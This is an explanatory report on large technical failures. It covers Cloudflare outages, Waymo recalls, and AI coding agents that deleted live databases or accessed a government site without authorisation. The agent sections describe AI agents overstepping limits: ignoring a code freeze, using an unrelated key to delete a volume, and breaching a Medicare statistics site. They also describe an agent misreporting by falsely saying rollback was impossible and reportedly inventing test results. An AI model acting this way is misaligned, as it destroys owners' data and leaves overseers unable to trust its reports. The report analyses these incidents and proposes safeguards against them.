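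A program that can't read its new configuration can stop, continue with a default value, or keep using the last configuration that worked.

Stopping makes sense when letting the wrong person through would be worse than letting nobody through. Cloudflare Access, which checks people's identity before they reach a company's internal applications, also failed that day. Most people who tried to log in got an error page, and nobody whose login failed reached the application, which was much safer than admitting everyone. A bot score is different because most websites are open to the public anyway, and a few hours of extra bots usually cost a shop less than a few hours without customers.

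Stopping may not keep the protection in place, because some organisations respond to an outage by routing their traffic around Cloudflare, which bypasses its filters. Krebs on Security (2025) published a list of questions for organisations to ask themselves afterwards, including what emergency routing changes they had made and whether they planned to undo them.

A default score keeps sites online, but no single score suits every customer. A default of zero blocks real visitors wherever a site's rules block low scores, and a default of 99 lets in every bot that the site relies on the score to stop. A ticket seller in the middle of a sale might rather block real visitors than let in bots, while a newspaper might prefer the reverse. After another outage in December, Cloudflare (2025) said that some services would probably let customers choose.

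Keeping the last good file would have been the best choice on 18 November. A new file came every five minutes, so the model would have missed about 36 files in three hours and might have been slow to recognise some new bots. But engineers ended the outage by restoring an old file anyway, and sites could have stayed up from the start if the proxy had rejected the bad files itself.

The drawback is that an old file can become a silent failure. If nobody notices that the updates have stopped, the file may be weeks old before customers complain about bots. Cloudflare promised in December that the system would log the error, but that helps only if someone reads the log. An alarm that goes off when the file is more than, say, an hour old would be more reliable.

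### Checking files that the company made itself

Programmers usually check data from users carefully, because it may contain mistakes or attacks, but they trust files from their own systems more. Prince promised that Cloudflare would check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks files from users.

Simple checks would have caught this file. The generator could have refused to publish any file that listed the same feature twice or was much longer than the previous one. Checking there would have been better than checking in the proxy, because the bad file would never have been sent out. But adding checks is not enough without a plan for what happens when a file fails them. FL2 already had a check that caught the bad file, and the outage happened because the programmers had not planned for that case.

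A file can also be within the size limit and have the wrong contents. If the duplicates had brought the total to 120 features, the file would have passed FL2's check. The model might then have ignored the extra rows or calculated wrong scores, and no crash would have alerted engineers. To catch wrong scores, Cloudflare would need to score sample requests with both the new file and the previous one and compare the results.

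### What Cloudflare changed

In May 2026, Cloudflare (2026) announced that it had finished the work that would have prevented the outage. If a machine can't read a new configuration, it now keeps the old one. If it has none, the bot detector lets traffic through. New coding rules ban `unwrap()` outside tests and build scripts, and AI reviewers flag violations for a human to check. The company also created backup access to 18 key services and held an emergency drill with more than 200 staff.

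A new system, Snapstone, releases configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if monitoring detects trouble. Cloudflare says a file like November's would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. This is plausible for the crash, since any monitoring would include error codes. It's less certain for the bot scores of zero, because each team chooses what to monitor and the announcement doesn't mention them. Gradual release also takes time, which is awkward for a file that changes every few minutes. Cloudflare doesn't say how long the bot file now takes to reach the whole network.

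Letting traffic through without a score may also be difficult, because if the software still records an unscored request as zero, rules that block low scores will still block it. The December plan mentions giving such traffic "a passable classification", which would avoid the problem, but the later announcement doesn't explain what score the customer's rules will use.

### Later outages

On 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after the bot detector failed, Cloudflare had another outage. It lasted 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Engineers had used a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a faulty rule, to turn off an internal testing tool. They had never used it on that type of rule, and doing so triggered a bug that had been in the old proxy for years. This time, only the old proxy returned errors.

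The kill switch, like the feature file, went out through a system that changed every server within seconds. Cloudflare believes gradual release for configuration would have helped, but it had not finished introducing it. The incident also shows a risk in one of Prince's November promises, to add more global kill switches. A kill switch has to act quickly to be useful, so a mistake in one also spreads quickly.

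On 20 February 2026, a change made as part of the repair programme caused an outage of just over six hours. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a cleanup program that was supposed to fetch only those customers' internet address blocks that were awaiting deletion. A mistake in its request made the server return every block, and the program began deleting them. As in November, a query returned far more than its programmer expected, and the program that received the result acted on it without checking its size.

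The program worked through the blocks one after another, so an engineer could stop it after it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306. This supports Cloudflare's case for gradual changes. Recovery was slow because some customers had lost more of their settings than others, and the planned system for restoring a saved state was not yet in use.

Both outages happened before Cloudflare finished its programme, so they don't show whether the completed version works. The disruption of 22 June 2026 doesn't show this either, since Cloudflare was investigating a cut fibre cable as the cause, according to *Widespread outage hits X, Reddit, Teams, Cloudflare and other services* (Combs, 2026). On 3 September, users reported another outage, but Cloudflare denied any significant disruption. Even several quiet months would be weak evidence that the changes work, because before November 2025 Cloudflare had gone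 more than six years without losing most of its core traffic.

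## Waymo's robotaxis, school buses and a city-wide power cut

Cloudflare's servers failed together because they all received the same file. A robotaxi fleet can also fail together because its cars run nearly the same software. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless cars in 15 American metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. That December, a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars standing in the street, some of them waiting for a person to answer a question.

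### What an operational design domain covers

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, asked Waymo for its ODD in each area when it investigated how the company's robotaxis behaved around school buses. That letter, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), defines an ODD to include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road.

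Waymo's recalls and service announcements show part of its operational design domain (ODD). The cars drive only in certain areas, and Waymo has offered freeway trips in five of them. Since April 2026 it has also kept cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding is raised.

All these conditions describe a single car's surroundings. They don't cover the rest of the fleet or its support staff, including how many cars may need help at once and how quickly someone has to answer. NHTSA's definition would allow a company to add such conditions.

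An ODD also doesn't show how well a car handles the conditions listed in the ODD. School buses are common on the streets where Waymo drives, so the cars that passed them were probably inside their ODD.

### How the cars came to pass stopped buses

All 50 states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm (a sign that swings out from the side) extended. On 17 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation because of a media report about a Waymo in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and past the stop arm.

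Waymo explained the cause in its recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path.

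The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the August release, so engineers who tested the new predictions in isolation could have missed the problem. OpenAI similarly approved several changes to GPT-4o that looked fine separately. Waymo's report doesn't describe how the company tested the release.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on before the bus had retracted its arm. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the fault. The Austin school district in Texas discovered its own cases after the Atlanta report, when its police reviewed video from on-board cameras and found Waymo cars passing school buses. Travis Pickford, the district's assistant chief of police, said the bus drivers had not reported these cases, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin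 ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

### A recall by software update

On 30 October, Waymo decided to send out a fix without waiting for its next scheduled release. It updated the fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November. Its safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, and Waymo filed the report on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

In an ordinary recall, owners take their cars to a dealer for repair. Waymo owns its cars and had already updated them, so this recall required no dealer visits. It still served a legal purpose by putting the defect and the remedy on the public record and giving NHTSA a specific repair to check later.

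### Violations after the update

On 20 November, the district told Waymo in a letter that it had recorded 19 violations since the school year began. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) describes one of the five, in which a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during the hours when school buses ran. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

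Those five violations are weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November. Some or all of the cars involved may still have had the old software. The old software can't explain violations after that date. By mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

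One of them, on 12 January, had a cause the November update did not address. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The update had changed how the software weighs waiting for a school bus against clearing its path, which doesn't help if a person tells the car that there is no active school bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, so it's unclear why the worker got it wrong.

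Five human drivers passed the same bus. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that the cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week and do better than people. He also pointed out that Austin had recorded more than 10,000 violations by human drivers in a year. But human drivers encounter school buses far more often than Waymo's cars do, so a fair comparison needs the number of violations per encounter for both.

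### What would show that the fix had worked

Waymo reports that it validated the November update. Such a test can show that the car now behaves correctly in the situations engineers have reproduced, but it can't rule out other causes of the same error, such as a wrong answer from remote staff or a failure to recognise a particular bus's signals. In December, Waymo collected data on the Austin district's buses, apparently to help its cars recognise their signals, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). This suggests that the recalled fault may not have been the only problem.

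A small test can also miss a fault that is still there. Suppose an updated car would wrongly pass one stopped bus in every 1,000. The chance that it gets through 500 independent test encounters without a violation is:

0.999^500 ≈ 61%

So this test would usually approve a faulty car. With 3,000 encounters, the chance of a clean result drops to about 5%. Waymo's fleet meets that many buses in about a week, if "thousands" a week is right, but the company would have to check every encounter, including those nobody complained about.

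Austin's figures are too small to show much about the rate of violations. The school district had been recording about 1.5 a week. Allowing for holidays, perhaps five or six school weeks passed between its letter and mid-January, so the old rate would have produced about eight violations. The district recorded five, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Waymo may also have had a different number of cars on the road.

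In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether the recall had fixed the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished the update, so the update hadn't ended the violations. This doesn't show that the cars got worse, because the period after the update was much longer than the period before it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

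That is encouraging, and Waymo's later improvements may be the reason. But the period includes the summer holidays, and a car only gets a citation if a camera or an officer catches it. Better evidence would be the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus before and after each update, on the same routes and with the same cameras. NHTSA has asked Waymo how often each vehicle has met a stopped school bus, which would provide the number of encounters. Waymo would need to keep counting after later releases too, because the original fault came from a release that was meant to change something else.

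### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed several Waymos stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's cars treat a junction with no working traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm their choice before they go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was smaller, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. On 20 December, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and some cars waited for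 answers in streets that were already congested. Waymo's account does not give the number of requests or stalled cars.

Waymo suspended the service, told cars to pull over and returned them to depots in groups. By Sunday evening it was running normally again, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

Waymo classifies its system as Level 4. The NTSB says a Level 4 system should manage failures and stop safely without a person taking over. Stopping is usually sensible when a single car can't handle a situation, but if dozens stop at once during a power cut, they can block fire engines and police cars.

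### How a queue forms when requests coincide

An example with invented numbers shows why staffing that is generous on an ordinary day can fail. Suppose a fleet has 900 cars and each sends a request for help once every five hours on average, so the fleet sends three requests a minute. If ten people answer them and each request takes a minute, the team can handle more than three times the usual load.

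If the cars send requests independently, more than ten will arrive in the same minute only once every two or three days, and the team will clear the excess almost immediately. Eighteen requests in one minute would happen about once in 500 years. A manager using this calculation would conclude that the team was big enough.

Now the power fails in a third of the city. Within ten minutes, the 300 cars there each reach a dark signal, and 150 of them ask for confirmation, which adds 15 requests a minute to the usual three. The team receives 180 requests in those ten minutes and answers 100, leaving 80 cars waiting. The next car to ask will wait about eight minutes for an answer that takes one minute to give.

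If the same 150 requests had been spread over a day, they would have raised the average from 3 to 3.1 a minute, and nobody would have noticed. The calculation failed because it treated each car's request as independent of the others, when in a power cut the cars all ask for the same reason.

| | Requests per minute | Answers possible per minute | Cars waiting after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 3 | 10 | Usually 0 |
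| Power cut in a third of the city | 18 | 10 | 80 |
| Same power cut, twice the staff | 18 | 20 | 0 |
| Power cut in the whole city, twice the staff | 48 | 20 | 280 |
| Power cut in a third of the city, but only one car in ten asks | 6 | 10 | 0 |

The example leaves out how waiting cars affect the queue, so a real queue could grow faster or more slowly. Waiting cars don't reach more dark signals, which reduces new requests, but they also block other cars, which may then need help.

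Hiring more people works up to a point, but a team large enough for a city-wide power cut would be idle nearly all the time. Waymo is instead reducing the number of questions by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, as in the table's last row. It also removes some human checks at junctions where a mistake could cause a crash, so Waymo needs to know how often those checks had corrected the car. If staff nearly always confirmed the car's choice, the checks mostly added delay.

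A company could also decide in advance what a car should do when its request gets no answer. For instance, the car might pull over after 30 seconds so that it doesn't block a lane while it waits. Engineers would have to test this by simulating many cars sending requests at once, because a test of one car at one dark junction would pass.

### What Waymo's crash rates show

Waymo defends its safety record with crash rates per mile. It compares its cars' crashes on trips without a human driver with the crashes people have in the cities where it operates. In December 2025 it claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Potter gives more recent claims of 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The calculation is:

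Reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crashes per mile / human drivers' crashes per mile)

An 82% reduction means that where human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes over the same distance, Waymo's cars had 18.

Crash rates are a fairer measure than totals for a growing company. Crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, but the rate per million miles is falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Waymo had passed 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about two million a week. NPR reports that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. The exact percentages depend on the crash figures for human drivers, which have to come from similar roads and count crashes in the same way. But reductions of 80% or 90% are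 large enough to allow for considerable error in the comparison, and someone deciding whether robotaxis reduce injuries overall should take them seriously.

Overall crash rates don't show whether Waymo had fixed the school-bus problem. None of the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the recalled fault involved a collision, so those violations added nothing to the crash rate. Even if they had made crashes more likely, the rate would barely have changed. Suppose the fleet meets 5,000 stopped school buses a week and drives a twentieth of a mile near each one. That is 250 of its two million weekly miles. If those miles were 100 times as dangerous as the rest, the overall crash rate would rise by only about 1%.

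The crash rate is also a poor measure of the disruption the cars caused during the power cut. A car stopped in a junction drives no miles, and any delay it causes to an ambulance or a full bus doesn't count as a crash. A city would need other figures, such as how many cars stopped in traffic lanes and for how long.

### Floods, construction zones and a freeway ban

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo struck and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA and later the NTSB opened investigations. Unlike the incidents in which Waymos passed school buses, this one counts in the crash rate.

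On 20 April, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected the water, slowed down and drove in. The same day, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars may drive, using weather-related controls and map changes, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Adding these limits was much quicker than teaching the cars to handle floods, but they work only if Waymo can predict where the water will be. In May, the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

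Waymo's cars had even more trouble with freeway construction zones. In six incidents in Phoenix in April, cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes such incidents to cars failing to recognise the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The second explanation resembles the school-bus fault, in which the reasonable aim of keeping out of a bus's way overrode a more important one.

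Waymo stopped freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and began installing new software on 16 June. It started to return to freeways on 25 June, and every car had the update by 29 June. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

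California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The company then suspended driverless freeway trips everywhere else. The ban will stay in place until Waymo shows that its corrections work.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo is still working on the remedy. The other concerns junctions where police direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished the update for this recall on 6 November.

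## Coding agents that deleted live data

AI agents deleted databases belonging to SaaStr, a business community, in July 2025 and PocketOS, a software firm, in April 2026. Waymo could correct its cars' behaviour by sending them new software, but new software doesn't restore deleted data. SaaStr and PocketOS both got their data back, although at first they believed they had lost it.

An agent here is a language model that issues commands through tools. The model only produces text. A program around it finds the commands in that text, runs them and adds the results to the conversation. The model then writes its next command, and this repeats until the model reports that it has finished. The tools might edit files, run tests or manage a company's servers.

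The damage an agent can do depends on its tools and its credentials (the passwords and keys that give it access to a system). A server normally carries out a command sent with a valid key, whether a person or a model wrote it.

### Replit's agent deletes a database during a freeze

Replit sells a coding agent that builds software from instructions in plain English. Jason Lemkin, SaaStr's founder, tried it in July 2025 and wrote about it online, starting with a blog post on 12 July, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He soon complained that the agent made changes he hadn't requested and invented data, but Tom's Hardware reports that he was still positive about the tool on the eighth day. On the ninth, he discovered that the agent had deleted a live database. It held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies,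 according to Fortune (2025).

The project was under a "code and action freeze" at the time, meaning nothing in the live system should change. Lemkin had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them. But the database still accepted the agent's commands, so the freeze worked only as long as the model followed it. Removing the agent's permission to change the database would have prevented the deletion regardless of what the model wrote.

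The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and recovered the data, as Vanlightly recounts. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund. He said an agent working in development had deleted data from the production (live) database. According to SFist (2025), he promised to separate the development and production databases and improve rollback.

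This separation protects live data from mistakes made during development, but it also means that rolling back the development system no longer restores the live one. Replit's *Data recovery* page now lists a different method for each. Customers can return a live database to an earlier moment with a point-in-time restore. If an agent deletes records at 10:00 and the owner restores the 09:59 version at 16:00, the deleted records come back but six hours of new orders disappear, unless someone adds them again. Replit's Core plan keeps seven days of history, so a customer who discovers a deletion eight days later can no longer recover the records this way.

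### PocketOS and the misplaced key

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the company's coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a problem with credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and the volume contained the live database. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* confirms the date.

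The agent had used a token, a digital key, from a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He wrote that Railway had never warned him the token could also delete volumes, and that every Railway token had the same unlimited power. Abdelwahab confirms in Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that this token gave access to the whole account. He says that Railway did offer narrower tokens, but that its process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

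A token limited to the staging environment would have prevented the deletion. However, a token for managing customers' domains probably has to work on the live system, so it would be more useful to limit what the token can do, for example by letting it change a domain but not delete a volume. The narrower project and workspace tokens that Abdelwahab describes limit where a token works, and he mentions detailed permissions only for outside apps that act on a user's behalf.

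Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds. The same deletion took effect at once when requested through the API, because Railway had designed the API for automated programs that engineers had written in advance.

Crane thought he had lost the backups too because, according to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume also deleted its backups. The newest copy he could find elsewhere was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers were arriving to collect cars. Some newer clients were missing from the database, although the payment system was still charging them.

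Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, and Crane announced this on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware. His original post was written before the recovery, so it overstates the permanent loss. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable to the customer, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, but he doesn't say which copy Railway used. Crane could neither see nor restore the disaster backups, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

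### Agents' accounts of their own mistakes

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken every principle it was given. Crane called this a "confession" in his post. Lemkin's agent wrote that it had "panicked". Such explanations are weak evidence about the cause, because a model may apologise even when its decision was right, as Drew Breunig observed of Claude.

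Abdelwahab confirms one part of the confession, that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. The agent also admitted breaking a rule against destructive commands in git, a program that records versions of code. Deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command, so the agent violated the rule's intent but not its wording. Written lists of forbidden commands often omit the one that causes the damage.

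False statements about a system's current state can do more harm than a poor explanation of what happened earlier. If Lemkin had believed the false claim that rollback was impossible, he might have started rebuilding a database he could have restored. An agent that finds an empty database can easily write that the data is gone without looking for a backup. Replit's agent also reportedly made up test results, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page. This failure is silent because a developer who reads that the tests passed has no obvious reason to investigate.

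Agents can also report their mistakes correctly. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a case where Claude Opus 5 confused a live database with a test one, then reported that it had destroyed the data and was to blame. Backups saved only part of the data. A user can't tell whether a report is accurate from how apologetic it sounds. It's more reliable to check the server logs for what the agent did and ask the hosting company whether it can be undone.

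### Amazon disputes the cause of a Kiro outage

In December 2025, Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending, failed in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported two months later that the interruption lasted 13 hours and followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, which had reportedly chosen to "delete and re-create the environment" it was working on. The report relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. One source said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

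Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action, that no customers had contacted it about the interruption, and that the newspaper's claim of a second outage was false. Amazon also says Kiro asks for authorization by default, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

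These accounts are compatible on the main point, because the access settings may have allowed Kiro to delete the environment and Kiro may have chosen to do it. An engineer with the same permissions could have caused the same outage, as Amazon says, but may not have been as likely to. Deleting and rebuilding is a reasonable way to repair a test system, but a person would usually hesitate before doing it to a service that customers were using.

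Amazon responded in part by requiring peer review for access to live systems. This fits Amazon's own diagnosis, but it would also help if the agent's judgement were the problem, because a second person could catch a bad plan. Without Amazon's internal report, outsiders can't tell what Kiro proposed or what the engineers approved.

### Reverting the model does not revert its actions

Replacing a model changes what an agent does next but does not reverse the commands it has already run. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o, the next answer each user received came from the earlier version. If PocketOS had switched to a different model a minute after the deletion, the database would still have been missing. Undoing the effects of commands requires a copy of the data or some other way to reverse each action.

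Actions fall into three classes, which call for different safeguards.

| Class | Examples | Suitable safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Editing code when every version is saved; deleting a test database that a script can rebuild | Separate test and live systems; a saved version before each change |
| Reversible at a cost | Deleting a live database that has a backup elsewhere; taking down a service that engineers can rebuild | Delayed deletion; backups beyond the agent's reach; practice in restoring them |
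| Irreversible | Deleting the only copy of a file; sending an email; revealing a secret | Confirmation by a person, or no permission at all |

How reversible a deletion is depends on the surrounding system as well as the command. On the Friday of the PocketOS deletion, Crane had good reason to think the loss was permanent. By Monday, it had proved reversible at a cost. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, so a customer who made the same mistake now could cancel the deletion before it took effect.

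An agent's mistakes do little harm in a test system that is separate from the live one, but the separation has to include credentials. PocketOS already had a staging environment, and its agent reached the live system because it could access a key to it. A developer who gives an agent access to a test system should also check which keys are stored on the same computer.

Delayed deletion helps when someone notices the mistake quickly, as Crane did. It doesn't help if nobody notices until the delay has ended, or if the agent has permission to skip the delay. A customer may also want to remove sensitive data immediately, which is a reason to let a person, but not the agent, override the delay.

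Backups protect against deletions that are discovered late, provided the agent's credentials can't delete the backups too. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes how Alexey Grigorev lost two websites and 2.5 years of records. Claude Code was using Terraform, a program that creates and removes sets of servers from a written description. The description included a live site that Grigorev hadn't meant to touch, and when Claude Code removed everything in it, the snapshots he had counted on as backups were deleted too. Amazon's support staff helped him restore the data in about a day. He now regularly tests that he can restore the database, so that he would discover an unusable backup before he needed it.

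Grigorev also reviews every Terraform plan and runs destructive commands himself. Confirmation takes time, so it works best when it is rare. Suppose an agent runs 500 commands a day, five of which delete something. Approving all 500 at ten seconds each would take 83 minutes, and the developer would probably stop reading them. Reviewing only the five deletions, at a minute each, would take five minutes. The request also has to identify what the agent is about to delete, since nobody at PocketOS would have known from "Delete volume?" that the volume held the live database. Crane adds that the agent must not be able to complete the confirmation itself.

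Railway now encourages customers to connect agents through a service with a fixed set of tools, which limits what an agent can do. Abdelwahab claims this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue", but an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, so the customer also needs the other safeguards.

Sometimes there is no copy to restore. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that reportedly wiped a finished season from a production server, erasing months of work. If the report is right, nobody can restore the lost edit, though people can edit the season again from any surviving footage.

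### Australia learns of a breach after 12 weeks

Crane knew about his deletion almost immediately, but the Australian government took nearly 12 weeks to learn that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to one of its websites in June 2026. The website publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching public spending on medicines as a task during internal training and evaluation. The model was experimental and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products.

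Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The access took place on 18 June US time, which was early on 19 June in Sydney.

| Date in Sydney, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access to the Medicare statistics site |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date |
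| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity team sees the email |
| 15 September | The team confirms that the site has a vulnerability |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese discusses the breach publicly |

OpenAI took up to eight weeks to discover the access and, after documenting the breach, another four to email the agency. It found the breach during a review of earlier activity, which it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, a company that hosts AI models. The review covered billions of training and evaluation runs, so some delay in discovery was understandable. The delay in reporting is harder to excuse, and OpenAI apologised for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

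The Australian government also missed chances to learn of the breach sooner. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that its systems had not detected the access, and that Albanese said an investigation would examine why. OpenAI sent its email to an address for tip-offs from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

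OpenAI's descriptions of the breach also changed. The September email said OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the company's later statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), includes credentials among the items the model retrieved. An agency can replace exposed credentials, but has less reason to hurry if it believes they are safe. Both accounts say OpenAI found no access to individual patients' records.

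OpenAI can delete its copies of the files, and Services Australia can change its passwords and repair the site, but neither can undo the disclosure. The delay would have mattered even more if the agent had deleted data, because Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions and the seven days of history on Replit's Core plan would both have run out long before 12 August.

### OpenAI pauses a long-running model

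In July 2026, OpenAI said it had temporarily suspended internal access to a model designed to work on its own for long periods, after staff saw it take unwanted actions that pre-deployment tests had not revealed. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model*, OpenAI used these incidents to create new tests, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring.

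The pause prevented more unwanted actions by the model, but anything it had already changed outside OpenAI had to be dealt with separately. A long-running agent can take many steps before a person looks at its work, and each step may seem harmless on its own. OpenAI's new monitoring system therefore evaluates the whole sequence of steps and can stop a session partway through.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company monitors all internal deployments that use tools. The Medicare breach happened at an earlier stage, during a model's training and evaluation. For that stage, OpenAI now favours training its most advanced models without live internet access, which would keep an agent away from government websites even if monitoring missed something. Customers can't apply the same restriction to a coding agent that manages their live servers, because it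 needs the connection to do so.

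## What an average score leaves out

OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not revealed the behaviour that led it to pause its long-running model. Developers usually summarise test results as an average score over many cases. The score is easy to calculate, and buyers can use it to compare models from different companies. The model with the higher score also tends to do better on new data. But experiments since 2019 have found large differences in how models behave, both between models and between groups of patients, that the average didn't show.

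### Better scores usually carry over to new data

By 2019, developers had spent years improving image classifiers on two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and might only have fitted their models to those particular test images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) checked this with new test sets, built by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy dropped, but the models ranked in almost exactly the same order. Each percentage point gained on the old test went with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet ones, so the gaps between models widened. They would have shrunk if developers had only fitted later models to the old images.

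*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found a similarly strong link for larger changes in the data, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. The link held across model designs, amounts of training data and training times. It was weaker for some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 images and for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images. A hospital therefore has less reason than a wildlife survey to assume that the model that scores best on the test will also perform best in use.

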